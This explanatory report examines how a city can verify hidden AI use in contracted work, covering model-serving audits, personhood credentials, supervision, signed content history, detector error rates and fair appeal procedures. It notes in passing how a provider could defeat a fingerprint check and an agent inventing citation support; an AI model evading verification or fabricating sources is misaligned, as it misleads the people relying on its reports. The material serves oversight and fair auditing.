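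The shared seed makes this check much stricter than a statistical test of returned text, which has to accept any reply the model might plausibly have written. Provider and auditor agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Within 300 tokens, the method scored above 0.999 out of 1 at separating honest services from ones using 4-bit compression. It adds no overhead for the provider, and the auditor can process a finished reply several times faster than the model wrote it.

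The method is weaker when the auditor must allow for many kinds of hardware. With Qwen3-30B-A3B running on two types of GPU, honest results varied so much that the auditor could hardly tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. A stricter alternative is to make the reruns identical. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted a way to do this. An auditor using the same hardware and software could then demand an exact match.

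The auditor needs the weights and the seed. The provider must not choose the seed, because it could try many until one fit its reply. No seed is needed if the service lets customers turn off random sampling, and Karvonen and colleagues have used this approach to check several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B.

Another version needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. The provider sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values along with the reply. But the fingerprint proves only that the advertised model processed the text, so a provider could take text from anywhere, run it through that model and send a perfect fingerprint.

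### Personhood credentials

None of this helps when the city wants a person's judgement. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials in 2024, in a paper that South and colleagues cite, as a way to tell real people from software online without giving up privacy. In outline, an issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. The person's phone stores the credential with a secret number, and calculates a separate pseudonym for each website:

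pseudonym = H(secret, website)

H is again a function that is practically impossible to reverse. The phone then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the pseudonym is backed by a valid credential. Someone who answers the city's survey twice has the same pseudonym both times, so the city can reject the second response. But the city can't match that pseudonym with the one the same person uses on another website.

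Each credential is issued to one real person, and using it proves that whoever controls the phone has access to it. A landowner who wanted 500 false responses about the tram route would have to obtain 500 people's credentials, which is far harder than starting 500 agents. But people could still lend out their credentials or let a chatbot choose their answers.

The best-known system is World ID. Its app became available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but its "proof of human" still requires a visit to an Orb, the company's scanning device, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). A city that demanded this proof would exclude residents who live far from an Orb or don't want to be scanned. In interviews for *Personhood Credentials* (2025), people's views of such credentials varied widely.

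World has also launched tools for banks that combine the credential with checks on AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). Linking an agent to a verified person gives a bank someone to hold responsible. For the city's survey, this would be nearly the opposite of what is needed, because an agent with a real person behind it would pass.

### Identity checks and supervised work

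An ordinary identity check compares a face with an official document. It often includes a liveness check to rule out a photograph, such as asking the person to turn their head. A pass is evidence that a live person resembling the document's photo was in front of the camera at that moment. The city would learn the engineer's name, which it needs to confirm her qualifications, but not who or what did the work an hour later. Repeating the check at random times makes it harder for her to hand over the account, but doesn't stop her from consulting a model between checks.

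Recording a worker's screen gives more direct evidence of how she did the work. Some labelling firms take screenshots at random intervals, but these can miss a chatbot. If a worker has one on screen for five minutes of each hour, and six screenshots are taken per hour at independent random times, the chance that at least one of them shows it is 1 − (55/60)⁶, or about 41%. A continuous recording would show it every time, but someone would have to watch the recording, and it would miss a chatbot used on a phone.

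To rule out the use of a phone, a supervisor has to be in the room. The supervisor can then vouch that a particular person did the work between two and five o'clock, using only the materials on the desk. No city will pay for three weeks of supervision while an engineer writes a braking chapter. It could supervise just the afternoon in which she works out the safety margin from data she hasn't seen before. The data has to be new to her because, if she had it the night before, she could have asked a model and memorised the answer.

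Supervision is also the most intrusive of these schemes. A camera in a home films the family, and a screen recording may capture another client's confidential drawings. Supervising the engineer at an office in the city's transport department would avoid both problems, but the engineer would have to travel there.

### Signed content history

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a way to attach a signed history to a file. A camera that supports it calculates a hash of each photo, records how and when the photo was taken, and signs both the hash and the record. An editing program can add a record of each change, including the use of an AI tool, and link it to the previous record. Anyone with the file can check the signatures and see whether the image has changed since the last record. Some cameras and AI image generators already add these records.

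The signature proves that the holder of a certain key made these statements about the file, and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the statements are complete. In the tram report, a signed photo of a worn brake pad would be good evidence that a camera took it, though someone could have pointed the camera at a screen showing an AI image. A missing history means little, because many programs delete it when they save or upload a file.

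It is harder to prove that a person wrote a text. A word processor could sign a history showing that the engineer typed the chapter over three weeks, but the history wouldn't show whether she was reading from a chatbot on another device. If she copied the chapter into an email, the email wouldn't include the history.

### What each scheme establishes

The table assumes that each scheme works as designed. No scheme alone can establish whether the principal had authorised the AI, because that depends on the contract and on records of authority such as delegation credentials.

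| Scheme | Was AI used? | Which AI? | Was it authorised? | Cost | Privacy burden | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Yes, for the attested step | Exact version if open-weight, otherwise the same file each time | No | About 1–8% of throughput on a busy, well-configured machine | Low, as it hides data from the operator | Physical tampering, and calls to unattested models |
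| Cryptographic proof | Yes, for the proved reply | The model behind the commitment | No | 41–94 times the computing for each proved reply | Low with zero-knowledge, otherwise a proof can leak weights or prompts | Served model differs slightly from the original |
| Recomputed sample | Yes, for the sampled replies | A close match to the auditor's copy | No | One extra run per sampled reply | Auditor reads prompts and replies | Closed weights, and small changes across mixed hardware |
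| Personhood credential | No | No | No | An enrolment visit for each person | Possible body scan, but no name for the website | Lent credentials and chatbots |
| Identity check | No | No | No | A few minutes per check | Name, face and document | Everything after the check |
| Recorded or supervised work | Only use that the recording or supervisor can see | Only if the screen shows it | Partly, if the supervisor knows the rules | Hours of staff time | High | Second devices and answers prepared beforehand |
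| Signed content history | Only if a tool recorded it | Only if the tool named the model | No | Low once tools support it | Times, devices and edits | Missing records, and retyped or copied text |

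## Choosing checks and acting on a suspicion

The city can't afford every check on every piece of work, and most checks will sometimes lead it to suspect an honest person. It should choose checks based on how much harm hidden delegation could do, whether anyone can verify the result directly, and which form of delegation is likely. A wrong safety margin could kill someone, so having a second engineer spend an afternoon checking it is justified, while a copied complaint summary warrants little more than an automatic log.

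| Work | Likely hidden delegation | First check | If doubts remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | An engineer or agent uses a model | Recompute it | Ask for the spreadsheet |
| Safety margin | A model makes the judgement | The engineer defends it in person | Supervised calculation with new data |
| Complaint summaries | Workers paste from a chatbot | A request not to use AI, and a paste log | Short live repeat |
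| Yes/no labels | Workers copy an LLM's answers | Agreement score for the whole batch | Supervised comparison group |
| Complaint-sorting service | Model substitution | Statistical test on real traffic | Attestation or proofs |
| Agent's draft | Sub-agents and models inside tools | Compare the final message with the trace | Ask the tool's company |

If the stopping distance is right and the engineer used no confidential data, the city has little reason to ask what calculated it. A check must also fit the likely form of delegation. For example, Sehgal and colleagues point out that Prolific's LLM check covers only open-ended questions, so it misses AI help with choices and ratings. They found more AI use in longer and better-paid tasks, so the city should check those more often.

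### How many accusations would be false

Suppose the city runs a check with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate on 1,000 summaries. The 8% in the table is the share that Xu and Malkin flagged on Prolific, and the 1% is the rate in the ChatGPT histories.

| Share delegated | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 8% | 72 | 46 | 61% |
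| 1% | 9 | About 50 | 15% |

The same result follows from a short formula:

correct flags / wrong flags = (delegated share / honest share) × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

The last fraction is 90 / 5 = 18. At 8% delegation, the ratio is (8 / 92) × 18, or about three correct flags for every two wrong ones. At 1%, there are two correct flags for every 11 wrong. For nine in ten flags to be correct at 1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

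Some vendors report rates that low. Pangram's chief executive put its rate at roughly one in 10,000, according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt*. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* repeats the company's figures that 98.7% of flags are correct and that the false positive rate is 0.6%. Both figures can hold only if at least 31% of the answers in the test were AI-generated. A customer with less AI use than in the test should expect a smaller share of flags to be correct.

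False-positive rates can also rise outside the vendor's test. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), researchers set a detector to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, then ran it on web pages saved before 2022, where almost every flag had to be a mistake. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Menus and templates on web pages may confuse a detector, so the rate for the city's summaries might be lower.

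Checking the same person repeatedly raises the risk of a false flag. With a 5% false-positive rate and independent errors, an honest worker who submits ten summaries has a 40% chance of at least one flag. A rule that blocks workers after their first flag would therefore remove many of the most productive honest ones.

The city also has to consider the consequences of acting on a flag. Suppose each delegated summary it misses does €10 of damage to the analysis, and each refusal to pay an honest worker does €20 of harm. If 8% of summaries are delegated, rejecting everyone flagged prevents €720 of damage but causes €920 of harm. Paying everyone and replacing the flagged summaries at €2 each prevents the same damage for €236. At 1% delegation, even replacement costs more (€118) than the damage it prevents (€90), so the city would do better to keep the flagged summaries. These euro amounts are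 invented, but they show that the best response depends on how common delegation is.

### When two checks agree

Acting only when two checks agree looks like an easy way to protect honest people. If two checks have the error rates above and err independently, both will flag 65 of the 80 delegated summaries at 8% delegation, and only two of the 920 honest ones. If the second check repeats the first one's mistakes, however, all 46 honest workers stay flagged. The general rule is

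honest work flagged by both = honest work flagged by the first × chance that the second flags it too

If that chance is 40% rather than 5%, both checks flag 18 honest workers.

Such overlap can have an innocent cause. A worker who isn't confident in English might write in a word processor, correct the grammar there and paste the result. The paste log would flag the pasting, and a text detector might flag the tidy prose.

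*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which AI detectors made overlapping errors. Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native writers, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, whereas independent errors would have produced about three such essays at most.

Detectors that work differently can have unrelated false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* compared a trained classifier with a method based on how predictable the words are. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, both wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. Their misses overlapped more than their false positives did, and the misses of two Pangram detectors overlapped even more. On one benchmark, Pangram's commercial detector missed 36% of the AI texts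 that its free detector missed, but only 4% of those the free detector caught.

A second detector from the same company is therefore a poor choice for a second opinion. The city would learn more by combining a paste log with a conversation about the complaint.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) shows that the detectors in Liang's study were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the essays by non-native writers, the average flag rate fell from 61.3% to 11.6%, so using AI made the essays look more human to the detectors. Those detectors are out of date, and Schnell also cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test and found no evidence of bias against non-native writers.

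*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. The false-positive rate was 0% for Binoculars, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT, 88% for RADAR and 100% for a detector that ranks how predictable each word is. Four detectors that rely on word-by-word predictability each flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts, so agreement among those four that a text is AI-written would be worthless as evidence.

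A human editor's corrections raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate to 32% but lowered another detector's from 17% to 8%. Park and colleagues had no native speakers' manuscripts for comparison and didn't test the leading commercial detectors. Their results are a strong reason to test a free detector before choosing it, but they don't show that every detector is unfair to non-native writers.

Detectors can fail worse in other languages. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one public detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh and tended to rate human text as more machine-like than AI text. The evidence about autistic writers is weaker. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, found that a 2019 detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums on Reddit and 1.5% from general ones. They couldn't confirm who was autistic, and few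 overseers would use that detector today.

Writers report losing work or changing how they write after AI detectors flagged them. In 2024, Kimberly Gasuras, a reporter for 24 years, told Germain in *AI Detectors Get It Wrong. Writers Are Being Fired Anyway* that a freelance platform had flagged her work, ignored her reply and later suspended her. A copywriter sent his client a timestamped draft history but still lost the work, which he said had provided 90% of his income. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, told NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that several detectors had flagged a sample she wrote herself. Her prospective client said the flags were not the deciding factor, but she now avoids dashes and leaves out some commas to make her writing look more human.

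Nobody has independently confirmed that these writers used no AI. But ignoring a writer's reply and dismissing a draft history would be bad procedure even if the flags were right.

A worker correctly flagged for using AI may also have misunderstood what the client expected. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers and their clients, found that 25.9% of clients expected workers to volunteer that they had used AI, while only 8.6% of workers said they would. Some clients' "no AI" policies still allowed workers to use it for drafting. Most of the freelancers interviewed expected to lose a dispute over AI use and said they would accept the outcome, so a lack of complaints would not show that the city's decisions were fair.

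### How many items to audit

Some checks, such as opening a source or interviewing a worker, are accurate but too slow to use on everything. The city can use them on a random sample. If a share *q* of the items is delegated, the sample size that gives a 95% chance of including at least one is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − q)

For small shares, this is about 3 / *q*. At 5%, it gives 59 items. The auditor must also recognise the delegated item. If the audit recognises only half of such items, *q* in the formula becomes half as large:

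| Share delegated | Items needed if the audit recognises all | Items needed if it recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

With 59 items and an audit that recognises half, the chance of finding a case at 5% delegation drops from 95% to 78%.

Even if nobody delegated anything, a check with a 5% false-positive rate would have a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 59 items, so one flag would be no evidence of a problem. The auditor needs either to use a check that almost never flags honest work or to compare the number of flags with the number expected by chance.

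The supplier must not choose the sample or know it in advance. An auditor who confirms that a worker hid AI use should next examine that worker's other submissions, because a few workers may account for most of the hidden use, as they did in the chat histories.

### What researchers do when they suspect AI use

In Velutharambath and colleagues' June 2026 survey of 155 researchers, 44 of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers had seen LLM use. They relied mostly on impressions, such as an AI-like style or very fast work. Nineteen mentioned overly fluent or generic answers, and 14 mentioned formatting marks typical of chatbots. Only five had used a detector, and nine had been told by the workers.

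Their responses varied widely, and each researcher could report several:

| Action | Researchers, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Excluded the data | 25 |
| Kept the data with a label | 12 |
| Analysed the data separately | 11 |
| Kept the data without special treatment | 6 |
| Rejected the submission | 17 |
| Blocked the worker | 17 |
| Withheld payment | 7 |
| Reported the worker to the platform | 7 |
| Confronted the worker | 7 |
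| Took no action against the worker | 13 |

Seventeen researchers rejected submissions and only seven confronted a worker, so at least ten rejected work without reporting that they had confronted anyone. Very fast work can justify excluding an answer, whatever the reason for the speed, but an AI-like style is weak grounds for withholding pay. The survey probably overstates how often researchers see LLM use, because those who had encountered it were more likely to respond. But some of the 56 who didn't report LLM use may have missed it.

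### A fair response

A fair response to a suspicion starts with rules set before the work begins. Northeastern University's *Guidance Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) tells researchers to state in advance what will disqualify someone from payment. It also warns that strict thresholds can reject real people and skew the sample.

When a check raises a suspicion, the city should first save the submission, the logs, the check's settings and the instructions the worker saw. It should then consider whether the task caused the flag. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* advises against LLM checks on tasks that require outside research, because pasting and switching tabs are part of the job. It also advises against bot checks where participants need accessibility tools.

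Next, the city should tell the worker what it noticed and ask how they did the work. A short live repeat, such as summarising a new complaint during a call, can provide evidence that the finished text lacks. Schnell explains why with a formula for the lowest average error that any check can achieve when human and AI work are equally likely:

lowest error = ½ × (1 − D)

*D* measures how different the evidence looks in the two cases, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A good follow-up question can raise *D*, which no detector can do by analyzing a finished summary. If *D* rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the lowest possible error falls from 20% to 5%.

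But a live repeat tests what the worker can do now, and nerves or poor spoken English can make an honest person do badly. It can also clear up one suspicion and raise another. CloudResearch interviewed suspected bots by video and found that they were people abroad who spoke little English, as its cofounder Leib Litman explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

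Whether to pay a worker and whether to use their data are separate decisions. Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?* distinguishes rejecting a submission, which withholds pay and damages the worker's record, from excluding it from the analysis, which does neither. Suspicion alone justifies only exclusion. For its most serious flag, however, Prolific recommends a brief manual review and then rejection. Where LLM use is rare, many of those flags could still be wrong, so the city should ask the worker before rejecting the submission.

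Workers also need a way to appeal. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* tells them to message the researcher and then use a dispute process. A person reviews the case before Prolific puts an account on hold for flags from these checks, but repeated flags can lead to a temporary restriction that its support team can't lift. At the city, someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal and see all the evidence, including any details the city keeps from workers to protect its checks. The ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, says its score should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions".

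Neil Clarke, who edits a science-fiction magazine, told NPR that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation". This approach protects a writer's reputation and suits a magazine that owes nothing for unsolicited stories. But the city's workers have already done the job, so rejecting their work without telling them why would deny them both their pay and a chance to reply.

Finally, the city has to correct any results that the work affected. Prolific recommends setting the exclusion rule before collecting data, logging each exclusion and reporting the analysis with and without the doubtful responses. Suppose 300 of 1,000 summaries mention a safety problem, including 53 of the 118 flagged ones. The share is 30% with the flagged summaries and 28% without them. If the city would act whichever figure is right, it doesn't need to settle every case. If its decision depends on which figure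 it uses, it should check who wrote the flagged summaries, because excluding them might mainly remove non-native speakers' accounts of passengers' complaints.

### A plan for the tram contract

The tram contract has three tiers: the consulting firm, the freelance engineer, and the company that sells her agent. The contract allows AI drafting if the engineer discloses it, but it reserves the safety margin for a person. The city could plan these checks before anyone starts:

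| Tier | Main risk | Routine check | Who does it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Nobody checked the AI-assisted text | Check 59 random references and figures, plus all that support a main conclusion | City, before the final payment |
| Engineer | A model chose the safety margin | A 45-minute interview in which an official changes an assumption | City and a second engineer, after the first draft |
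| Agent | Hidden sub-agents, tools and models | A rehearsal on a harmless document, then a comparison of the trace with the cited standards | Firm, before and after drafting |

Everyone who sets a safety margin is interviewed, so being invited isn't an accusation. The city doesn't use text detectors because the contract permits AI drafting, so a flag wouldn't establish a breach. It doesn't give the agent access to its drawings because no later check could undo a leak.

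Suppose the 59 items include two references that don't support the sentences citing them. Both concern wet rails, and the trace shows that the agents never opened one of the two standards. The city asks the firm and the engineer to preserve their prompts, traces and drafts. The firm asks the summarising tool's company which model handled the relevant request, and gives the request's time and number. The city then tells the engineer which two references it is questioning and gives her five working days to explain.

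If she misread her own notes, she corrects the passage and the matter ends. If the agent she disclosed invented the support, she corrects the passage, and the firm checks every other reference the agent supplied. If she used a second, undisclosed model, she redoes the affected work at her own cost. The city can terminate only for deliberate concealment, and an official from another department hears any appeal.

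Meanwhile, the city pays for the undisputed chapters and withholds only the cost of redoing the wet-rail passages. The second engineer recalculates the wet-rail stopping distances. If the safety margin changes, the city tells everyone who received the draft, and the corrected report states the cause, unlike Deloitte's list of changes in Australia.

If the tool's company has deleted its logs or refuses to answer, the city records the model as unknown. The city should not hold this against the engineer, who reported before she started that the agent's seller accepted no audits and wouldn't name the outside models.
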